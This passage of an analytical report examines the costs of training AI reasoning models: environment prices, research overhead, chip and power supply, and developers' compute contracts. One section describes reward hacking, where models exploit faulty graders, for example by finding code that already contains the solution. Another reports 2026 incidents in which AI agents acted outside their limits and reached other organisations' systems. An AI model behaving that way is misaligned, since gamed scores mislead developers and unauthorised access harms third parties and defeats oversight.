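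Training on laboratory science would cost even more. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at a single problem would cost $32,000.

### What environments cost

Developers have to build most of the tasks for reasoning training, whereas pre-training could use existing text. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information on the market for these tasks from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. They use "environment" to mean the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction, such as "build a table of revenue by region", and a grader that checks the result. One copy of a program can support hundreds of tasks.

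| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| One unusually complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |

Developers pay roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment or task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A small group of people reported these prices, and some of them sell environments, but several independently gave the same range for tasks.

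These sums are small beside the cost of compute. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and 400 of them at $20,000 each would cost $8 million. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026. By Anthropic's own figures, $1 billion a year would be about 8% of its annualized spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

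Research overhead counts only compute, so it excludes the purchase price of environments. A developer's research could therefore become more expensive while its overhead stayed the same.

Good tasks are also harder to get than the spending on them suggests. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was fairly easy to find experts to write tasks, but hard to manage them and check their work. One founder said their company could earn more if it could produce tasks faster at the required quality. If other suppliers are in the same position, a developer with more money can outbid its competitors but can't quickly increase the supply of good tasks.

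Programming is an exception, because software can generate many tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel write that SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes afterwards, and the change breaks nothing that worked before. After all the checks, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

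Tasks also become less useful as models get better at solving them. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said developers might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Harder replacements usually take an expert longer to write and check.

### Comparing a task's price with its compute

Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should be willing to pay much more for good tasks, because training on a bad one wastes expensive compute. They value this compute at what a developer could earn by selling it to customers:

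compute per training run = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts

With 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, one task uses $480 of compute per run. If a developer uses each task five times across its experiments and final runs, the compute for that task costs $2,400. A purchase price of $1,000 would then be 29% of the $3,400 total, while a price of $200 would be only 8% of the total.

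If only one of the five uses is in a final run, the other four are research, and the task has a research overhead of 5 even though nobody has paid for it more than once.

The result depends strongly on how one values compute. Suppose a developer earns nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, as Anthropic does. If it counts only what the compute costs to supply, the five uses come to about $340, and a $1,000 task costs three times as much as the training. The customer price is the better measure if the developer is short of chips and gives up sales to train. The result also depends on the number of attempts per task. With 16, as in ScaleRL, all the compute figures fall by three quarters.

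Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they have an interest in high prices. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain found mostly lower prices five months later, though their upper figure of $2,000 was close to the prediction.

Checking tasks also uses compute. A developer that makes 64 trial attempts at each candidate task spends another $480 on each one at the customer price. If it rejects three candidates out of four, it spends $1,920 on trials for every task it keeps, almost as much as on all five training uses. This compute does count towards the research overhead, and it rises if models need harder tasks that are more often faulty.

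### Models that exploit the grader

A common fault is a grader that gives a high score for something other than solving the task. In a programming task, a model might look up a later version of the code that already contains the solution. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and training then makes it more frequent. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Building a robust grader usually takes many rounds of testing and repair.

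Grading errors do more damage on harder tasks, so a grader that was good enough for last year's tasks may be useless for this year's. Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. On a task that the model solves half the time, about 5% of the accepted attempts are wrong. On a task that it solves 2% of the time, 71% are wrong, because wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones.

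If a developer discovers a fault in the grader only after training, it has to fix the grader and repeat the run, and the failed run counts as research compute. Developers with large final runs have a strong reason to look for such faults in smaller experiments first, but a small or briefly trained model may not exploit a fault that a stronger one will.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research can also become more expensive because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Economists have studied this in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

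research productivity = rate of progress ÷ research effort

They measure progress as a growth rate and effort as the number of researchers. Where they have only spending data, they adjust it for pay to estimate that number. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, growing around 35% a year. But by the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year.

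Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for research on cancer and heart disease. Among the companies sampled, it fell by an average of around 10% a year, and it fell at more than 85% of them. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that time, so most of the fall comes from the increase in research rather than from slower growth.

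Falling research productivity therefore doesn't have to slow progress. Chips improved at a steady rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Developers of reasoning models can likewise make up for ideas being harder to find by doing more research, but only while they can keep increasing the amount they do.

One objection is that constant percentage growth is a strange standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. It is not surprising that this takes more people. For reasoning models, however, percentage growth is probably the right measure, because test scores have tended to rise by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in compute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections,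 including that ideas may be getting cheaper to produce and that the measurements may be flawed.

### Measuring research productivity in AI

Cunningham and colleagues use a related measure:

return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

One estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, mainly staff and experimental compute, both triple every year. The return on research effort is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, so a developer that wants to keep tripling its efficiency has to keep tripling its research effort.

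Because effort triples every year while the rate of progress stays the same, research productivity in AI, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by two thirds a year. The decline looks extreme mainly because effort has grown so fast. But the return on growth in effort is also lower than for chips, where 35% growth in density took only about 6.8% growth in effort, a return of about 5. The comparison is loose, since doubling a chip's density and doubling an algorithm's efficiency are different achievements.

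Other estimates are more favourable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three subfields of AI, though they call the uncertainty substantial. At those returns, a developer could triple its efficiency by doing 1.8 to 2.5 times as much research.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pre-training to tenfold a year for all stages of training together. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply returns to research between 0.37 and 2.1. Tripling efficiency therefore takes 1.7 times as much research at the highest return and about 20 times as much at the lowest.

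The measures of effort are weak too. Most figures for staff include people who don't do research, and outsiders don't know how developers divide their research budgets between salaries and compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, and the old measures of effort don't count this use.

It is also unclear whether research produced the measured progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better data, or from a few methods that save more compute as training runs get larger. In the second case, larger runs could improve efficiency even without new discoveries. None of these estimates measures reasoning training separately, and Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published little about how it scales.

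Diminishing returns raise the overhead only if they are steep enough. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fourfold a year and its research effort consists entirely of experiments. With a return of 1, it can triple its efficiency by tripling its experiments, and its final runs can grow faster than fourfold. With a return of 0.5, the same improvement takes nine times as many experiments, so the developer must shift compute away from final runs or accept slower progress. Published estimates include returns low enough to force this choice and returns high enough to avoid it.

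### What could make research cheaper

Better predictions from small runs would reduce the overhead the most. In pre-training, researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these methods. If a developer could test its ideas at a two-thousandth of full scale instead of a thousandth, it could run the same number of near-frontier experiments with half the research compute, and an overhead of 10.4 would fall to 5.7. ScaleRL's predictions are a first step for reasoning training, though they covered a much shorter range.

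Developers can also reuse much of what they build. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that developers can reuse for later models. Developers keep records of earlier attempts and use them in other stages of training, so an experiment can produce useful data even if the method it tested fails. They can also reuse much of the software for running thousands of attempts at once when they train the next model.

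Epoch AI believes developers have found more efficient training methods since o1 and o3. Whitfill and Wu point out that such methods make experiments and final training runs cheaper in the same proportion. Developers therefore get better models for the same money, but the ratio of research spending to final training spending doesn't change.

In his forecast for Epoch AI, Josh You guessed that research costs would move closer to direct training costs as the method matured, though he had no data on research costs. This seems most plausible for mathematics and programming, where developers have had the longest to learn which problems and graders work. But Barber and Denain found that demand was moving towards office work and longer tasks. Each new area needs its own environments and graders, so a developer that keeps adding areas may postpone the savings.

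### Safety work and the pauses of 2026

Developers also spend time and compute preventing their models from causing harm during training and testing. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of this work after AI agents acted outside the limits set for them, in some cases gaining access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company intended to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated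 Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Neither company published the cost. If OpenAI spends the projected $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, two weeks of that compute would cost about $730 million. The August pause must have cost less, because it covered only part of the company's work and OpenAI could use the idle chips for other work. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so a pause delays training runs but doesn't make later ones smaller.

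A single pause therefore has little effect on the long-term cost of research, but permanent safeguards could have more. If a second model had to check every attempt and used a tenth as much compute as the attempt, generation would take 10% more compute in both experiments and final runs. The cost of research relative to final runs would rise only if experiments needed more checking than final runs, or if safety tests led developers to abandon more of the models they trained.

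## How fast can the compute available to AI developers grow?

A developer's development compute is the product of three quantities:

D = W × s × d

The compute a developer has for development is the total computing power of the world's stock of working AI chips, multiplied by the share the developer uses and by the portion of that share left after serving customers. Suppose the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, a developer's share rises from 10% to 16%, and the portion left for development falls from 60% to 50%. Development compute then grows 2.5 × 1.6 × 0.83 = 3.3-fold. The world's stock can keep growing for as long as companies install more chips than they retire, but neither percentage can exceed 100%.

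### The world's stock of AI chips

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which hadn't appeared in the company's sales up to July 2026.

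The 2.5-fold annual growth is in sales of new chips. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's data, because the 2023 surge added many chips to a small stock. The two rates should now converge. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the peak computing power of about 20 million H100s, roughly three times the total a year earlier, so sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100-equivalents. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold and few chips are retired, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

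Some kinds of work gain more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. Agentic inference means running models on long tasks using tools, so each request carries a long record of earlier steps. The difference is probably due to memory, which limits text generation more than arithmetic does. A new chip with much faster memory can handle many more long requests even if its peak arithmetic speed has risen less.

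Reasoning training should benefit too, since generating attempts takes most of its time. If generation takes 70% of a training step and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the step takes 0.7 ÷ 1.8 + 0.3 = 69% as long. The same chips can then do about 1.4 times as many steps, so a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity has the effect of about a 3.7-fold increase. However, this is the gain for one year, and it would recur only if memory again improved faster than arithmetic.

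### Compute at the leading developers

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts these figures into computing capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, and by using the power that each model draws in a typical server. The result is 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. Computing capacity grew faster than power, which increased about threefold a year, because newer chips delivered about a third more computing per watt each year.

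Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming that chips enter use three months after they are sold.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
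| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

By median estimates, frontier labs together used about 38% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that their share was probably under half. That conclusion depends on how long chips take to enter service, which nobody has measured well. If the delay is six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and the same median estimates add up to 51%.

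OpenAI has said it will spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to two people who spoke to The Indian Express. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If chips keep delivering a third more computing per watt each year, Anthropic's compute will grow about 3.3-fold in 2026 but only 2.7-fold in 2027, hardly faster than the world's stock of compute. However, the 1.4-gigawatt figure is a rival's estimate, and other forecasts cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly fourfold growth that year.

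### How long a developer can outgrow the world

How long a developer can outgrow the world's stock by increasing its share depends on the ratio of the two growth rates:

years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(developer's growth ÷ world's growth)

If a developer has 12% of the world's compute, and its compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, its share grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. The share reaches 40% after ln(3.33) ÷ ln(1.6) = 2.6 years.

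Its share of new chips has to rise even faster. In a year, the developer adds three times the compute it already has, while the world adds one and a half times its stock. The developer therefore needs twice its present share from each year's new chips:

| Year | Share of new chips needed | Share of world stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 31% |
| 3 | 61% | 49% |
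| 4 | 98% | 79% |

In the fifth year it would need more chips than the industry makes. Long before then, it would have to outbid nearly everyone else.

Several developers are growing at once, so together they would reach the limit of the world's AI compute sooner than one would alone. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, they would hold about 80% within five years. If the world's grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three years, and the five largest developers, starting from 38%, would use every AI chip in the world after about two.

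A developer can also take over chips that are already running. In May 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceXAI had built for Grok. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of it. Google could therefore enlarge DeepMind's share by giving less to cloud customers or to the systems that recommend content. The rest of the world's compute serves smaller developers, companies that run openly published models, and uses such as biology and image generation. The leading developers can take chips from all of these, but doing so is a one-time gain.

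After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. If chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year, as they have in the past, spending would have to triple each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of present world output. Even with flat spending, the stock of compute would grow about 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029 on the sales assumed above, because each year's purchases add to it.

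### Packaging, memory and chip factories

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip. In 2025, packaging and memory were the bottlenecks rather than logic dies, according to the March 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

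Epoch AI reports that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components by May 2026. This could be because memory is scarce or because chip designs use more of it. When the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested in Anthropic, Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand its compute reliably.

Supply has nevertheless grown quickly for some buyers. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. A shortage of packaging and memory evidently didn't prevent this increase, although Broadcom may have obtained supplies that would otherwise have gone to other chipmakers.

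Logic dies could become the tighter limit if growth continues for several years. Epoch AI estimates that an existing factory needs about two years to add much capacity, partly because equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, so orders placed today cannot bring many dies from new factories before about 2030.

### Power and construction

If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold each year and each watt yields a third more computing, the power supplied to AI has to grow about 1.9-fold a year. AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

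Power and construction seem to be Anthropic's more immediate difficulty in 2026. Tom Brown, its compute chief, described in September "a huge shortage of the power and labor" needed to meet demand. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic first lowered its requirement to 200-megawatt sites and then became open to 50-megawatt ones, supplemented with batteries and natural gas. It also reports that in upstate New York, Anthropic's partner TeraWulf competed for electricians with the builders of a football stadium, and that Anthropic and TeraWulf asked the union for travelling electricians at extra cost. At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a 50-megawatt site can power roughly 45,000 of them. Anthropic would need 70 such sites to add the 3.5 gigawatts it wants next year.

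Developers also get power from outside the grid. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Observer notes that Reuters could not verify this. The rules for connecting to the grid may also change. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

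Construction has so far kept up better than these difficulties might suggest. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year, faster than the growth in chip sales. The record reflects the best-funded builders and doesn't show how long an ordinary site waits for power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to put delivered hardware into service in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. At that company, at least, data halls were finished before the chips arrived. If power became the main limit worldwide, unused chips would accumulate and the delay between sale and use would grow.

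### Finance

The largest cloud companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their own earnings, but Epoch AI reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud companies' spending has grown about 70% a year. Because chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, the companies can buy about 2.2 times as much new computing power as the year before, somewhat less than the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. To keep up even this pace, they now have to borrow or draw on reserves.

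Smaller cloud companies are in a weaker position. The analyst Nick Patience noted in November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% and that Nvidia had said its support for such companies would be "disciplined and selective". Elon Musk claimed in October that debt markets had almost shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk isn't a neutral source, since his company competes with them to rent out chips, but the bond yields are consistent with his claim.

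Anthropic can pay its bills for now. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), and its share sale in November raised about $81 billion. Its amended prospectus lists $70.7 billion of compute and other payments due in the year to September 2027. Its ability to pay in later years depends on revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the company's commitments fall due before the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves about $117 billion a year to pay until the end of 2030, compared with revenue at an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

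Anthropic's weak point is its suppliers' financing. According to the prospectus, if that financing fails, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Even a developer with plenty of cash can therefore be short of compute if the company that is supposed to build its data centre can't get a loan.

### Why larger investments take longer

Epoch AI has argued that growth in compute will slow even if no single resource runs out. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to increase it in steps and see the returns from each before paying for the next. But every larger step involves slower kinds of work:

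| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
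| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, although the same essay also gives a figure of eight months and describes four months as plausible. Investors then wait longer for each result, and the time between steps grows. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

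The following year, growth sped up instead of slowing down. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Investors had less reason to wait because revenue came quickly, with Anthropic's rising about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Developers also signed contracts for several steps at once, before seeing the returns from the first.

Some lead times were shorter than usual. Epoch AI had itself pointed out that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that scale typically took two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four to five years. The argument applies most strongly once growth requires new chip factories, a stage the industry is only now approaching. A developer can sign a contract today for compute in 2030, but the chips still have to be made first.

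### What Anthropic has ordered and when it arrives

Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead a developer now has to buy. Tom's Hardware compiled the main ones from the first public version of the prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Delivery or term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161 billion | part in 2026, more from 2027 | only on default |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion, estimated | 2028–2031 | terms not disclosed |
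| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | full capacity in December 2026, into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026–2033 | only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in limited cases, such as late delivery |
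| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | most of it, if Lambda fails to secure a site |
| AMD | over $20 billion, expected | first capacity in 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract |

By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion and ran to 2045. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments whose amount isn't fixed, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

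Anthropic appears to have already contracted for another year of roughly threefold growth in compute and infrastructure spending. Its compute and infrastructure cost about $22 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and the $70.7 billion due in the next twelve is more than three times as much. Payments and costs don't match exactly, since a company may pay for equipment before using it.

The later part is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that about a quarter of the commitments, $213.8 billion, are in contracts that either side may still be able to end or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due before October 2027. Two of these contracts ran into trouble within weeks. Patience reports that Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site, which allows Anthropic to end $34.9 billion of their agreement,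 and that Nscale had not found the financing for its $44.6 billion.

SpaceXAI is Anthropic's riskiest compute supplier. Its capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire annualized compute bill for the third quarter. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity in spring 2027, well before many of the replacements arrive. Anthropic may already depend heavily on SpaceXAI. In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.0 billion from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, and Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither filing connects the two figures.

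Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute but have become reluctant to provide more because they increasingly see it as a rival, according to reports that RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) summarises. Anthropic is responding with Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases its own chips and partners run the buildings. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

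### Do customers take compute from research or pay for more of it?

Compute used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and this competition has slowed the growth of development compute at OpenAI. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and Epoch AI believes it accounted for roughly half in 2025. If development's share fell from three quarters to half while total compute grew fourfold, development compute grew only 2.7-fold. At Anthropic, by contrast, development's share rose.

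Anthropic achieved this partly by limiting customers' usage, since demand, by its own account, exceeded its compute. In a November 2026 survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Some of those limits come from a company's price plan rather than a lack of chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it said the capacity would mainly ease such limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

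Over a longer period, revenue from customers pays for research. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, and about $4.50 of that remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If the next dollar of serving earned as much as the average one, moving $1 of compute from research to customers would pay for $4.50 of compute later. The actual return is probably lower, because Anthropic presumably serves its most profitable customers first. It is also delayed, because Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12–18 months ahead. Mowshowitz estimates that the company still had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year after all its research spending.

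That reasoning holds for one company but not for all developers together. If chip production can't respond for several years, more industry revenue mostly leads to higher bids for the same chips. The podcast host Dwarkesh calculates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that if a developer's revenue grows tenfold a year and its compute threefold, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue as the year before. The developer can use a larger share of its compute to serve customers, or earn more from each unit it uses for them. It would rather avoid the first option because that leaves less compute for training better models. If it earns more per unit, its suppliers can demand part of the gain. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the market rate for short rentals.

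Cheaper serving relieves some of the pressure on compute supply. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. But customers may respond by using more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that demand will exceed supply soonest for long agentic tasks, which would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

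So far, the leading developers have gained more from serving customers than they have lost. Anthropic's spending on development and internal use rose nearly fivefold while its revenue rose 14-fold. Developers with less revenue are worse off, because they have to pay the same rising prices for their experiments. SpaceXAI can now earn more than $1 billion a month by renting out chips it had bought for its own models. Colossus 1 may be a special case, because its mixture of chip types reportedly made it inefficient for training Grok. But every developer that owns chips now has to weigh what it might learn from its next experiment against what Anthropic would pay to use the chips for the same hours.

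## Can better algorithms or automated research make up for scarce compute?

A developer that can't get more chips can still improve its models by finding methods that need less compute. Reasoning training was one such method. It added little to the compute OpenAI had used to train an ordinary language model, yet it raised o1's scores as much as pre-training a far larger model would have. Whether developers can find more such methods depends partly on how much their research relies on compute and how much of that research AI agents can take over.

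### Reasoning training as an algorithmic advance

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o.

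Other tests and model pairs gave compute savings by factors of between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI also used a tenfold saving to explain GPT-5's smaller training run. On the tests that suit reasoning training, a saving of this size is equivalent to about 20 months of growth in compute at a rate of fourfold a year.

Part of this gain comes from longer answers. Like Ord, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor. It attributed about half of the gain to training and half to thinking for longer. If a tenfold gain splits evenly, training and longer thinking each contribute a factor of about 3.2, and the gain from longer thinking requires answers 10 to 20 times as long.

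The gain also varied by subject, and about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models barely did better at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken, perhaps because developers find such tasks harder to grade or have put less work into them.

Epoch AI thinks reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance, on these benchmarks, than the Transformer. The Transformer dates from 2017 and o1 from 2024. If advances this big arrive at random about once every seven years, the chance of another within two years is about 25%. But two cases are a very weak basis for a rate, and far more people are now searching, with far more chips.

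Advances like o1 may require a lot of compute, even though o1's extra training cost little. Reasoning training probably couldn't work until a base model could already solve some of the problems, and developers spent years scaling up pre-training before they had such a model.

### How fast algorithms improve

Most progress in algorithms comes from many smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues collected five estimates of how quickly such improvements reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. The table lists these estimates alongside the extra improvement needed if compute growth slows. If growth in training compute fell from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales now grow, algorithms would have to improve by an extra factor of 1.6 every year to keep overall progress at its old pace.

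| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Gain needed to make up for slower compute | Required speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small runs | 1.5× | 2.4× | 116% |
| Pre-training, leading runs | 2.5× | 4× | 51% |
| Pre-training, overall | 3× | 4.8× | 43% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5× | 5.6× | 38% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10× | 16× | 20% |

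A modest acceleration of research would be enough if the highest estimate is right, but algorithmic progress would have to be more than twice as fast if the lowest is right.

The estimates differ partly because some leave out everything after pre-training, including reasoning training. The estimates also can't isolate the effect of algorithms. Researchers usually measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement they expect from more compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. But the rest also includes the effect of better data and any error in the compute figures. If a model used three times as much compute as analysts believe, they will credit its developer with a threefold efficiency gain that didn't happen. Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, so this error could be large.

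Measuring progress against a fixed target avoids some of these problems. The training needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a method that reduces the training it needs may do little for a leading model.

### Improvements that only work at scale

The gap between small and leading runs in the table matters most when chips are scarce. If algorithmic progress comes mainly from methods whose benefits appear in larger runs, slower growth in compute also slows that progress.

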